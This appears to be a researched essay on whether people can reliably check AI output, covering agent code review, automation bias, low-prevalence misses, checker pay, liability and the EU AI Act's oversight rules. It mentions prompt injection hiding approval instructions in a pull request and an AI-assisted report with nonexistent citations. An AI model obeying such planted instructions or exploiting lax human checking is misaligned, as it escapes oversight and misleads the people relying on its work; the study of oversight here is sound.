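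AI review also creates more output for people to check. Among people who had seen AI-generated comments on pull requests, 89% had checked whether the comments were valid or relevant, and 28% of respondents found AI feedback difficult or slow to verify at least half the time. In addition, 54% said that AI comments missed at least one important issue at least half the time, so reviewers still have to read the code to find the rest. These results may explain why, as Woodruff reports from the Harvard update, people still do most of the reviewing even though 79.1% of the firms have adopted AI review tools.

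A survey by the engineering publication LeadDev gives a similar impression, but it is best treated as a collection of opinions. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey of 377 people (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). Of the respondents, 45% said review capacity was the biggest bottleneck in software delivery. Although 82% said developers still review most or all AI-written code by hand, 58% said they understand what such code is meant to do but not every detail.

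Developers' impressions of pull request size don't seem to match the records. In the LeadDev survey, 67% said pull requests had become larger, and developers at the company studied by Newman and colleagues also said they saw oversized ones more often. But in both versions of the Harvard study, lines of code rose only slightly faster than the number of pull requests, which implies that the average pull request grew by about 6%. Developers may be remembering a few enormous ones, or the firms in the Harvard study may differ from those in the surveys.

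### The case for ending human review

Monperrus, a computer scientist at KTH Royal Institute of Technology, thinks mandatory human review is outdated. He argues that agents can read the whole file, its history and all its tests, while a human reviewer typically reads only the changed lines. Agents can also repair a fault and test the repair, and they don't get tired. He says they can explain any part of the code on request, in place of the knowledge colleagues pick up by reviewing it.

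He also argues that human review of agents' code gives people false confidence. Agents write plausible code whose errors are hard to spot on a screen, so people approve it because it looks right and passes its tests. As agents catch more defects before a person looks, each human review finds less but takes as much work as before. He proposes that an independent agent review the code and give people a summary, and that people step in when the agents are unsure or the risk is high.

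The proposal is less sweeping than his title suggests. He would keep human review for long-lasting architectural decisions, security-critical code in regulated systems, and changes that depend on requirements the agent can't see. Some companies have gone further. Newman and colleagues report that the security company StrongDM instructs its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans". By contrast, guidelines from the Debian operating system project and the security organisation OWASP require a human to review every pull request.

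Faster review could increase software output a lot. Woodruff reports a simulation in the Harvard update in which output rises 57.8% by 2031 if review continues at its current pace, and 341.4% if review speeds up as much as coding does. Five-year model projections are very uncertain, but the difference is large enough to explain why managers would want to remove the human reviewer.

Monperrus is right that the benefit of human review shrinks as fewer defects remain. Suppose a review costs $50 of a developer's time, one pull request in 50 still has a serious defect after the agents have checked it, and the reviewer catches half of those defects. By the break-even rule, human review is worth its cost if catching a defect saves more than $5,000. If only one pull request in 500 has a serious defect, catching one has to save more than $50,000. Catching a defect in a payment system could still save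 that much, but catching one in an internal dashboard almost certainly wouldn't.

But he can't show that most routine changes have already reached that point, because he has no estimate of how many defects remain after an agent's review or how many of them people would catch. Much of his evidence comes from SWE-bench, which tests whether agents can fix reported problems in real programs, not whether they can find faults in someone else's change. Agents have improved since he wrote in June 2026, which probably helps his case, but researchers still need to compare agents and people on code with known defects, as he acknowledges.

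The Harvard results also count against his claim that human review of agents' code is a formality. Reviewers asked for more changes after firms adopted agents, and bug reports didn't rise. An AI reviewer might have made some of those requests just as well, but people were evidently doing more than approving whatever looked plausible.

A second agent may miss the same defects as the first. If two reviewers each catch 80% of defects independently, only 4% get past both, but if they miss exactly the same ones, 20% do. To address this, Monperrus suggests using several different models and requiring them to agree. That should help, though how much depends on how different their mistakes are, which he lists as an open question. In the LeadDev survey, 47% said their organisations rely on agents to review code that those same agents wrote, which is where the reviewer is most likely to repeat the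 writer's mistakes. Monperrus also concedes that an attacker could hide instructions in a pull request telling the reviewing agent to approve it, and that nobody has a complete defence against this.

The most serious objection, to my mind at least as strong as any about bugs, concerns the people who would handle the risky changes.

Woodruff reports that people who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews in the Harvard update. People gain some of that knowledge by reviewing ordinary changes. One developer told Newman and colleagues that code review was the main way to keep up with what was happening in the product, and so was reluctant to let an agent do all of it. An agent can explain the code, but a developer who has stopped reading changes may not know what to ask. A team that stops reviewing routine changes may, after a few years, have nobody who understands the system well enough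 to judge the high-risk changes that Monperrus wants people to keep reviewing.

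## How long runs of correct output affect the checker's attention

People tend to catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. The break-even calculations assumed instead that a checker catches the same share however accurate the AI is.

Suppose a clerk has compared 500 extracted figures with their invoices and found no errors. The clerk's attention may have faded, which psychologists call the *vigilance decrement*. Or the clerk may look just as hard but want stronger evidence before calling a figure wrong, because errors are so unlikely. This caution contributes to the *low-prevalence effect*, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Or the clerk may see a discrepancy and accept the AI's figure anyway. This is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's wrong answer when one's own judgement or the available evidence should have shown the error.

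Fading attention and too much trust in the AI need different remedies. A break might restore attention, but a well-rested clerk can still trust the AI too much. Deliberately skipping the check is a separate problem, which depends more on pay and rules than on attention.

### A higher threshold or a lost ability

In signal detection theory, a checker's ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones is separate from their willingness to call an output wrong. The theory assumes that every output arouses some suspicion, and that the checker rejects any output whose suspicion exceeds a threshold. Wrong outputs arouse more suspicion on average, but the two groups overlap. The checker's ability, or *sensitivity*, is the distance between the two groups' average suspicion, measured in standard deviations. It is written d′ and is different from the detection probability d.

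The table shows two ways a checker's detection probability could fall from 0.8 to 0.5. Correct outputs have an average suspicion of zero, and suspicion has a standard deviation of one for both correct and incorrect outputs.

| Checker | d′ | Threshold | Errors caught | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2 | 1.16 | 80% | 12% |
| With a higher threshold | 2 | 2 | 50% | 2% |
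| With less ability | 1.16 | 1.16 | 50% | 12% |

Counting missed errors alone can't distinguish the last two checkers. The one with the higher threshold has also nearly stopped rejecting correct work, whereas the one who has lost ability still rejects it at least as often as before.

### Searching for rare targets

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search for targets in an artificial baggage-screening task. Participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

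Very rare kinds of target can be much harder to find. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An AI system with a 1% error rate may make a particular kind of mistake only once in several thousand outputs, so checkers could miss it more often than the overall error rate suggests.

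Training doesn't remove the effect. Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a test of newly trained airport screeners by Wolfe's group. Banned objects were rare in the first three sets of bags, common in the fourth, and rare again in the last. The screeners did better on the fourth set, and the improvement carried over to the last.

More experienced screeners show the effect too. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) reports a study in which 71 professional screeners inspected images for an hour on two occasions, once with threats in half of the images and once with threats in one-eighth. When threats were rarer, the screeners found a smaller share of them and raised fewer false alarms. Although they knew the proportions in advance, their threshold for reporting a threat kept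 shifting for the first 20 minutes. A checker's own experience of an AI system may therefore affect how they check its work more than its advertised accuracy does.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into a hospital's normal workload over nine months. Cancer remained rare, at about 1% of scans. The 14 radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 scans in a single laboratory session and missed 12%.

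The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be chance. Combined with the miss rates, these give a d′ of roughly 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory, so a higher threshold may not explain all the extra misses in the clinic. But there were only 50 cancers, and the settings differed in more than how often cancer appeared. Evans and colleagues doubt that motivation explains the extra misses, since the radiologists should have cared more in the clinic, where they thought the patients were real.

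People miss rare targets more often mainly because they need more evidence before reporting one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. This threshold was much higher when targets were rarer (a standardised difference of 1.80), while the average change in sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from non-targets, was small and could have been zero. The true shift in threshold is probably smaller than 1.80, because the smallest studies reported the largest effects, a common sign of publication bias.

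The shift was larger when people learned after every item whether they had been right, because the feedback constantly reminded them how rare targets were. Caruso and colleagues also cite experiments on road hazards and cancerous blood cells in which rarity did not clearly change the threshold unless people got feedback. People checking AI output seldom get immediate feedback, so laboratory studies may exaggerate the problem. But radiologists seldom get it either, and they still missed far more cancers in the clinic.

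Adding more checkers may not help if the rarity of targets affects them all the same way. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports that individual labellers and panels missed a larger share of targets when targets were rarer. Combining judgements usually reduced errors, but in one experiment where 10% of images contained a target, individuals missed more than half of the targets and panels missed even more.

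### Whether attention fades

In classic vigilance experiments, people watch for brief signals, and their performance often drops after 15 to 20 minutes. They miss more signals, raise more false alarms and respond more slowly, which points to a loss of ability. As *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* explains, screening is different because the image stays on the screen until the person moves on. Most AI output also stays in view, so a checker who is briefly distracted can still catch an error.

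The professional screeners' sensitivity didn't fall during their hour of work. Buser also followed screeners at a European airport for four months. One group, whose members could work for up to an hour at a time, inspected about 250,000 images. As a session went on, they decided faster and sent fewer bags for manual searches. They also detected fewer of the fictional threats that the system projected onto the X-rays, but only when inspecting many images per minute. This suggests that pace matters at least as much as session length when people check AI work.

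Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) put more weight on attention. They tracked mind wandering in 60 people who searched for targets present in either 10% or 50% of trials. Their title states the conclusion: *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*.

This can fit the threshold account, because someone whose mind has wandered may say "nothing there" by default, which lowers both detections and false alarms, much as a higher threshold would. Stopping the search early has a similar effect. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when targets are rare, people look at fewer objects in each image and are quicker to say that nothing is there. A shifted threshold therefore doesn't prove that the checker looked at everything and judged it cautiously.

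### Deferring to the machine's answer

Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh published the classic experiments on complacency with automation in 1993. Participants flew a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automated system monitored the engines. They missed more of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. But they monitored the system well when they had no other task, so competing demands on their attention contributed to the missed failures.

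Dratsch and colleagues' 2023 experiment is the best-known test of automation bias in mammography. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion, after seeing a category they believed came from a new AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
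|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These gaps overstate the harm from wrong suggestions, because right suggestions presumably improved some ratings. A comparison with unaided readings would measure that harm better. The system was also simulated, and it was wrong on 30% of the later scans, far more often than an AI people would call nearly always right.

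In a 2025 experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI marks. On scans where the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 63.3% of readings without the marks and only 23.3% with them. The rate fell from 60.0% to 46.7% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% for very experienced readers. Each percentage comes from just 30 readings, so experience may not protect readers as completely as these results suggest.

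Wrong advice can also make people worse at telling cases apart. In the face-matching experiments in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, published in January 2026, participants performed much worse when the AI's prediction was wrong, and they were less able to tell matching faces from non-matching ones. Their mistakes had no consequences, though, so they had little reason to be careful.

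People who check code can miss errors even when they think they are checking properly. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They were confident but missed silent defects because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would have exposed a fault.

However, experts sometimes reject correct AI output. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked. Both the first and second readers missed another 32 cancers. Training readers to distrust AI so that they accept fewer of its errors would therefore risk making them dismiss more of its correct findings.

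### Experiments that vary the AI's accuracy

These experiments show that people sometimes accept wrong answers, but not whether they do so more often as AI gets more accurate. Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* by having people decide whether images contained a T hidden among similar L shapes. A mock AI drew a box around any T it had supposedly found. Each of the 208 participants in the main experiment judged 120 images with a version of the AI that was right between 50% and 95% of the time.

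When the AI missed a T completely, participants found it 66% of the time if the AI was 70% accurate, 67% if it was 80% accurate and 52% if it was 90% accurate. When the AI boxed an L in an image without a T, participants only had to look inside the box to see the mistake, but they were significantly worse at noticing it with the 95% accurate AI than with the 50% accurate one.

Their overall results can be compared with those of someone who simply answered "yes" whenever there was a box.

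| AI accuracy | Wrong answers from copying the AI | Participants' wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 13% |
| 70% | 20% | 9% |
| 80% | 13% | 7% |
| 90% | 7% | 4% |
| 95% | 3% | 3% |

Copying the AI's answers gives a lower error rate than the AI's own, because the AI sometimes boxed an L in an image that also contained a T. As the AI became more accurate, participants consistently made fewer errors, but their own checking contributed less. With the 95% accurate AI, they did about as well as if they had copied its answers. They caught some of its errors but got a few images wrong that it had got right.

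The fall in detection was less clear in later experiments. When all the AI's errors were missed targets, participants found 48% of them at 70% AI accuracy, 43% at 80% and 37% at 90%, a decline that could be due to chance. In two further experiments, accuracy had no clear effect on how many missed targets people found, and they caught more of the false boxes at 90% accuracy than at one of the lower levels. Some conditions included only four errors of each type per person, so the estimates are noisy. They provide moderate support for a fall in detection as AI improves, but don't reliably show how fast it falls.

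Among participants who used the 50% accurate version of the AI, those who overestimated its accuracy answered correctly on 67% of the images it got wrong, compared with 85% for those who estimated it correctly. The kind of error people see may influence these estimates. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites earlier findings that people rate a system as less accurate after it fails at an easy task than after it fails at a hard one.

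### Looking less often can be the right choice

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that a missed failure doesn't prove complacency. Someone with several things to watch should rarely look at the most reliable one, so they will sometimes miss a failure even if they look exactly as often as they should. To show that a checker is complacent, researchers have to work out the best rate of checking and show that the checker checks less often than that.

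The best rate can fall surprisingly fast as AI improves. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who weighs the cost of checking against the benefit of catching errors, with each extra bit of effort catching fewer errors than the last. In a simple version, t minutes of checking catches a share 1 − e^(−t) of errors, and catching one is worth 100 minutes of the checker's time. If p is the AI's error rate, the checker should choose t to maximise

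100 × p × (1 − e^(−t)) − t

The best t is ln(100p), or zero if p is 1% or less.

| AI error rate | Best checking time per output | Errors caught | Undetected errors per 100 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.6 minutes | 80% | 1 |
| 2% | 0.7 minutes | 50% | 1 |
| 1% | None | None | 1 |

In this example, when the AI improves, an ideal checker cuts checking time until as many errors get through as before. At a 1% error rate, a checker who still catches half the errors is too careful. But at a 5% error rate, a checker who spends only half a minute on each output catches 39% of errors when it would be worth catching 80%. That would be evidence of complacency, provided the checker knew the error rate. If the checker thought the rate was much lower, the problem would be a mistaken belief.

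Raising the threshold for rejecting an output can also be the right choice when errors are rarer. If a missed error is 14 times as bad as a false rejection and 5% of outputs are wrong, a checker with a d′ of 2 does best with a threshold that catches 80% of errors and rejects 12% of correct outputs. If only 1% of outputs are wrong, the best threshold is higher, and the checker catches 51% of errors and rejects 2% of correct outputs.

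The objection is strong against studies that count only misses, and most real checkers have other work to do. It is weaker against Dratsch and colleagues' results, because the radiologists had only the mammograms to attend to and the later suggestions were wrong 30% of the time. It also doesn't specify whose costs and benefits count. In the model by Huang and colleagues, checking less can be best for a worker but bad for the employer, and a small difference in checking skill can determine whether a worker checks carefully or accepts everything.

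### How many errors get through when AI improves

Lower detection offsets part of the benefit of better AI, whether it reflects fading attention or a sensible use of time. Suppose an AI system's error rate falls from 5% to 1% and the checker's probability of detecting an error falls from 0.8 to 0.5. For 10,000 outputs, the expected number of missed errors falls from 100 to 50. It would have fallen to 20 if the detection probability had stayed at 0.8.

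| | 5% error rate | 1% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Errors made by the AI | 500 | 100 |
| Errors caught | 400 | 50 |
| Errors undetected | 100 | 50 |

The AI makes a fifth as many errors, but undetected errors only halve, from 1% of outputs to 0.5%, because the checker catches a smaller share of errors. If the checker had still caught 80%, undetected errors would have fallen to 0.2% of outputs.

The firm may not realise this because, as Naito points out in *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), an institution sees only the errors its checkers catch. Those fall from 400 to 50, so the improvement looks eightfold when it is twofold. If the firm responds by doubling its AI output, it will again have 100 undetected errors. The checking time per error caught also rises eightfold, from about two hours to nearly 17 if each check takes five minutes.

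The detection rate would have to fall from 0.8 to zero to cancel out the improvement completely. More accurate AI therefore reduces undetected errors as long as the checker still catches some errors and the amount of output stays the same.

### Which remedies work and what they cost

Breaks made no difference to detection in Buser's laboratory experiment. One group took a 10-minute break after every 20 minutes of screening, in line with European rules, so an hour's screening took 80 minutes. The other group worked for an hour without stopping and reported more distress, which is a good reason to allow breaks even if they don't improve detection. At the airport, screeners who could choose when to stop worked for about 35 minutes on average.

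The low-prevalence effect has been hard to reduce. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists several remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including having people search in pairs and forcing them to answer more slowly. Only one remedy, inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback, increased detection of rare targets. The bursts take time and also increased false alarms. Slower answers may still have some use, since Caruso and colleagues cite an experiment in which an enforced delay reduced the shift in threshold. But even a five-second delay per check would add nearly 14 hours to 10,000 checks.

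Misleading people about how many targets they have missed can also make them more willing to report one. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* supports this, but an employer would find it hard to keep lying to its checkers. Planting errors is a more honest way to make errors less rare, but it may not justify its cost. Inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity more than having two people screen, judging by the full title of *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

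Telling people which images matter most seems more useful than warning them that the AI might make mistakes. Matzen and colleagues told some participants that images without a T were the most important to classify correctly. Those participants spent longer on such images and found 51% of the targets that the 70% accurate AI missed, compared with 28% for people told just to do their best. The gain was much smaller when the AI was 90% accurate (38% compared with 30%). Warning people that the AI might miss targets didn't help them find more.

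General warnings have a modest effect. In an experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of people who were warned later said they had noticed errors, compared with 81.6% of those who weren't warned. A warning takes seconds, so even a small benefit may justify giving one.

Answering before seeing the AI's answer is one of the more promising remedies for automation bias. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* cites preliminary evidence that it makes people less likely to accept wrong advice. People who answer first can still rely too much on the AI, though. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents rated mammograms and then reassessed them with AI. When they changed their confidence but not their rating, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their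 own first judgement.

How much extra time it takes to answer before seeing the AI's version depends on the work. A radiologist has to examine the mammogram anyway, so giving an opinion first adds little. A professional doing a GDPval task would have to spend the full 404 minutes on it first, so the AI would save no time. For work like that, people could answer first on only a small share of tasks.

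Requiring people to justify each approval in writing might also make them look more closely, but none of these experiments tested that. If each justification takes 30 seconds, writing them for 10,000 approvals would take about 83 hours, nearly all of it spent on output that was already correct.

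## Why people approve without checking: pay, liability and sign-off rules

A clerk who approves 100 extracted figures without opening a single invoice has decided that checking isn't worth the trouble, rather than lost concentration. This is *rubber-stamping*, approving work without doing the check that the approval is supposed to certify. It often makes sense for the clerk, because when the AI is usually right, skipping the checks produces nearly the same work in less time.

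### Paying for correct results

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School describe a *human-AI contracting paradox*: the more reliable the AI, the more a firm must pay to get people to check it. In a simple version, the employer can't see whether a worker checks an output, but later learns whether the result was right and pays a bonus B if it was. Without a check, the result is right with probability a. A check costs the worker e in time and effort, and raises that probability by (1 − a) × d. The worker therefore gains by checking only if

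B ≥ e / ((1 − a) × d)

If a check costs the worker $5 and catches 80% of errors, the smallest bonus that works is:

| AI accuracy | Bonus per correct result | Average bonus paid per output |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $62.50 | $61.25 |
| 99% | $625 | $623.75 |
| 99.9% | $6,250 | $6,248.75 |

The formula is the same as for the cost of finding one error, but the employer pays this amount on nearly every output because nearly every output is right.

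In the earlier example of price quotations, each error caught saved $480. At 90% accuracy, a $5 check saves $38.40 on average, so a firm that could watch its staff would want every quotation checked, and would still want this at any accuracy up to 98.7%. A firm that can only pay staff a bonus for correct results would have to spend $61.25 per quotation to get the same check, so it does better without the check. On these numbers, the bonus is worth paying only if the AI is less than about 87% accurate.

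According to a Wharton summary, managers facing this problem may rationally delay using AI, or rely on it alone and accept some failures. They may also prefer a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged.

The result assumes that the employer can't observe the checking, that pay depends only on whether results are correct, and that the worker knows how accurate the AI is and cares only about money and effort. But many people also check because they take pride in their work, and some checks leave a trace. If the software records that a clerk opened an invoice, the firm can pay for checking by the hour, as it does for most work, though the clerk may not have read the invoice.

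The most important assumption may be that the employer can't fine the worker. At 99.9% accuracy, a fine of $6,250 for each wrong result would motivate checking as well as the bonus does. A worker who checked would pay it on only one output in 5,000, or $1.25 per output on average, and this average is the same at every level of accuracy. Few employers could impose such a fine, and few clerks could pay it. But a doctor or lawyer who might lose a lawsuit or a licence faces a similar penalty, so liability can keep people checking in cases where bonuses can't.

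### Whether a better contract would help

Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that no payment rule based only on correct results avoids the problem entirely. Their proof covers random spot checks, bonuses for the accuracy of a whole batch, and pay that depends on agreement with other workers. Spot checks don't help because nearly all the outputs the employer inspects are correct, whether or not the worker looked at them.

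Yin and colleagues prove a weaker result for complicated payment rules than for simple ones. If p is the AI's error rate, the expected payment under a simple bonus must grow at least in proportion to 1/p. For other rules, they show only that it must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of 1/p, assuming workers don't mind risk. When the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, 1/p becomes 100 times as large, but its logarithm only triples. A more complicated rule might therefore stay affordable for a long time as the error rate falls. They propose planting known errors and paying a bonus for correcting them, so that the reward for checking no longer depends on how often the AI fails.

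It also helps if workers can tell where the AI is likely to fail, which is why Wharton's summary recommends AI that is predictably good at some tasks and predictably bad at others. Suppose an AI system makes ten errors in 1,000 outputs. If the errors could be anywhere, the bonuses total about $624,000. If all ten are in a recognisable group of 100 outputs, where accuracy is 90%, the firm can pay the bonus on that group alone, and the total falls to about $6,100.

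AI can also weaken the incentive for careful work even if its accuracy doesn't improve. *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) assumes that AI reduces the effort needed for passable work more than the effort needed for careful work. Suppose a careful report used to cost a worker $100 of effort and a passable one $70, and AI cuts these to $80 and $20. Both are easier, but the extra effort for a careful report has doubled from $30 to $60, and so has the bonus needed to motivate it. The firm may then redesign the job around passable work at lower pay. In the paper's model, this can leave both the worker and the firm worse off.

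Colliard and Zhao (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, find that better AI can raise pay in finance because it makes workers who shirk more likely to succeed anyway, so employers have to pay more to discourage shirking.

These are models, and there is less evidence on how people respond to actual payments. In the experiment in *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), people and AI performed better together when bonuses targeted the cases where human judgement should add the most. But the bonuses also made the work more mentally demanding, and participants completed fewer tasks.

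Fahn and Li argue in an essay that firms reward visible documents and slides, while checking is slow and mostly invisible. They give the example of Deloitte Australia, which agreed in October 2025 to refund the government part of its fee for a 237-page report with apparent AI errors, including citations of papers that don't exist. They suggest counting the subtle errors people catch toward promotion. That could work while errors are common. But if the AI is 99.9% accurate, a checker who catches 80% of errors finds only one in every 1,250 outputs. The number found in a year would then depend heavily on luck, and checkers who want promotion might start reporting errors in correct work.

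### When a slightly better checker does worse work

So far the worker could only check the AI's output or accept it unchecked. Huang and colleagues add a third option, doing the task by hand. Workers in their model differ in how quickly they work unaided and how well they check, and each picks the option that suits them best.

In their illustrative example, that choice can change abruptly. The worker gets 75% of tasks right by hand, and the AI gets 65% right. The worker gains 8 units from a success and loses 6 from a failure. In the table, this worker spends 1.2 units of effort doing the task by hand. When a check finds an error, the worker redoes the task by hand.

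| Errors the worker's most thorough check would find | Worker's best choice | AI errors found | Final results that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | Do everything by hand | None to find | 25% |
| 36% | Give everything to AI and check it | 26% | 28% |
| 50% | Give everything to AI and check it | 45% | 23% |
| 67% | Give everything to AI and check it | 61% | 19% |

A tiny improvement in checking skill makes it worthwhile for the worker to switch completely from manual work to AI, and the employer gets more wrong results. The worker is still better off because checking takes less effort than doing the task. The switch is sudden because every task handed to the AI brings the worker the same gain, so if handing over one is worthwhile, handing over all of them is too. When Huang and colleagues assume that heavy use of AI becomes increasingly burdensome for the worker, some workers hand over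 only part of their tasks and the change is more gradual.

Better AI can have the same effect on a poor checker. If the worker's most thorough check would find only 17% of errors, the worker does everything by hand when the AI is 65% accurate. At 70%, the worker hands everything to the AI without checking, and the share of wrong results rises from 25% to 30%. This harm disappears once the AI is right more often than the worker. With very accurate AI, skipping the check still lets errors through, but the results may be better than manual work.

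Huang and colleagues also apply the model to one clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases with and without AI. The clinician matched the experts on every finding in 17 cases when working alone and in 15 with AI. The AI alone matched them in 14. The clinician's average time fell from 173 seconds to 117 with AI. According to the model, about 107 of those 117 seconds were spent checking, which caught only 9% of the AI's errors. The two-case difference could easily be chance, so the example illustrates how to apply the model but doesn't establish whether it's right.

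### Jurors and radiologists who disagree with AI

Liability can push people to check or document more than the expected loss warrants. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in cases where a radiologist had missed something, such as bleeding in a stroke patient's brain.

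| What happened | Jurors who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Radiologist missed the bleed, no AI | 56% |
| Radiologist and AI both missed it | 50% |
| Both missed it, and jurors knew how often the AI's negative results were wrong | About a third |
| AI found it but the radiologist did not | Nearly three-quarters |

Michael Bernstein, who led the study, thinks people may see AI as magic that gets everything right. That would explain why evidence of its error rate helped the radiologist.

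His group then tested whether the order of work matters. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who overruled a correct AI warning of a brain bleed. When the radiologist had looked at the scan only after seeing the warning, 75% decided the radiologist had failed in the duty of care. This fell to 53% when the radiologist had looked at the scan both before and after seeing the warning. The American Journal of Managed Care (AJMC, 2026) notes that 53% is close to the result without any AI.

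The second look didn't help the patient in this story, because the radiologist missed the bleed both times, but it could still be worth paying for. Suppose the extra reading costs $10 per scan, and one scan in 20,000 leads to a jury trial with $2 million at stake. Cutting the chance of losing from 75% to 53% then saves the radiologist's side an average of about $22 per scan, even if the extra reading never changes a diagnosis. It might also change some diagnoses, since answering first may protect against automation bias. Bernstein told AJMC in *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) that each practice will have to weigh the longer reading time against the legal protection.

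But liability also gives radiologists a reason to go along with the AI's warnings, because overruling a correct one looks so bad in court. Grayson Baird, another of the researchers, told Penn State that this leads to anxiety and unnecessary follow-up tests for patients. A radiologist who wrongly agrees with an AI's all-clear seems no worse off legally than one who worked without AI, so the threat of a lawsuit adds little reason to look harder at scans the AI marks as normal.

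German doctors and laypeople show a similar preference for following AI. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians about a doctor whose choice of chemotherapy dose had harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended the standard dose, Americans rated accepting the advice 5.45 out of 7 for reasonableness and rejecting it 4.74. German physicians rated them 6.03 and 5.31. When the AI had recommended an unusual dose, accepting and rejecting it got similar ratings. Following the AI was therefore safer or about equally safe for the doctor. The German physicians' ratings matter because German courts rely heavily on expert witnesses rather than juries.

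These participants all read short written cases and didn't deliberate with other jurors, and most real malpractice claims settle before trial. Hospital records do show signs of more agreement with AI, though. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) found that the median radiologist initially disagreed with about 20% of the AI's detections of pulmonary embolism, a blockage in a lung artery, and that this gradually fell to zero after the AI was introduced. Fear of liability may explain the drop, but the radiologists may also have learned that the AI was usually right, and we can't separate the two explanations using the disagreement rate alone.

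### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI, which includes systems that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. How much oversight is required depends on the risk, the context and how autonomous the system is.

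The Act is more specific about systems that identify people at a distance, for example from their faces. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police, border and asylum work.

None of this applies yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect a few days before then postponed most of the duties for high-risk systems. The new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products, according to the leasing industry association Leaseurope.

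Outside biometric identification, Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't require anyone to check every output, and it sets no minimum share of errors that people must catch. A company could train an overseer, record every approval and appear to comply, even if the overseer never rejected anything. A regulator could reply that such oversight isn't effective, but would need evidence that errors were getting through. The duty to keep overseers aware of automation bias may not help much either, because general warnings have had only modest effects in experiments.

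### Claims denied in 1.2 seconds

Probably the best-known example of people approving decisions without checking them is at the American health insurer Cigna. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) reported in ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* that a system called PXDX compared each claim's diagnosis with a list of tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for it. When the two didn't match, the system flagged the claim for denial, and a company doctor signed off the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

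That comes to about 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 25,000 hours at five minutes per claim. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that signing off 50 denials took about ten seconds and that the doctors didn't open the patients' files. Cigna said that the system relied on simple sorting rather than AI, sped up payment of routine claims, and was used only after patients had received treatment.

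The time per claim is good evidence that the doctors didn't examine individual cases. It doesn't show how many denials were wrong, since a mismatch between a test and a diagnosis may be a good reason not to pay. Appeals wouldn't show this either, because few patients make them. Cigna expected only about 5% of people to appeal, according to the ProPublica report.

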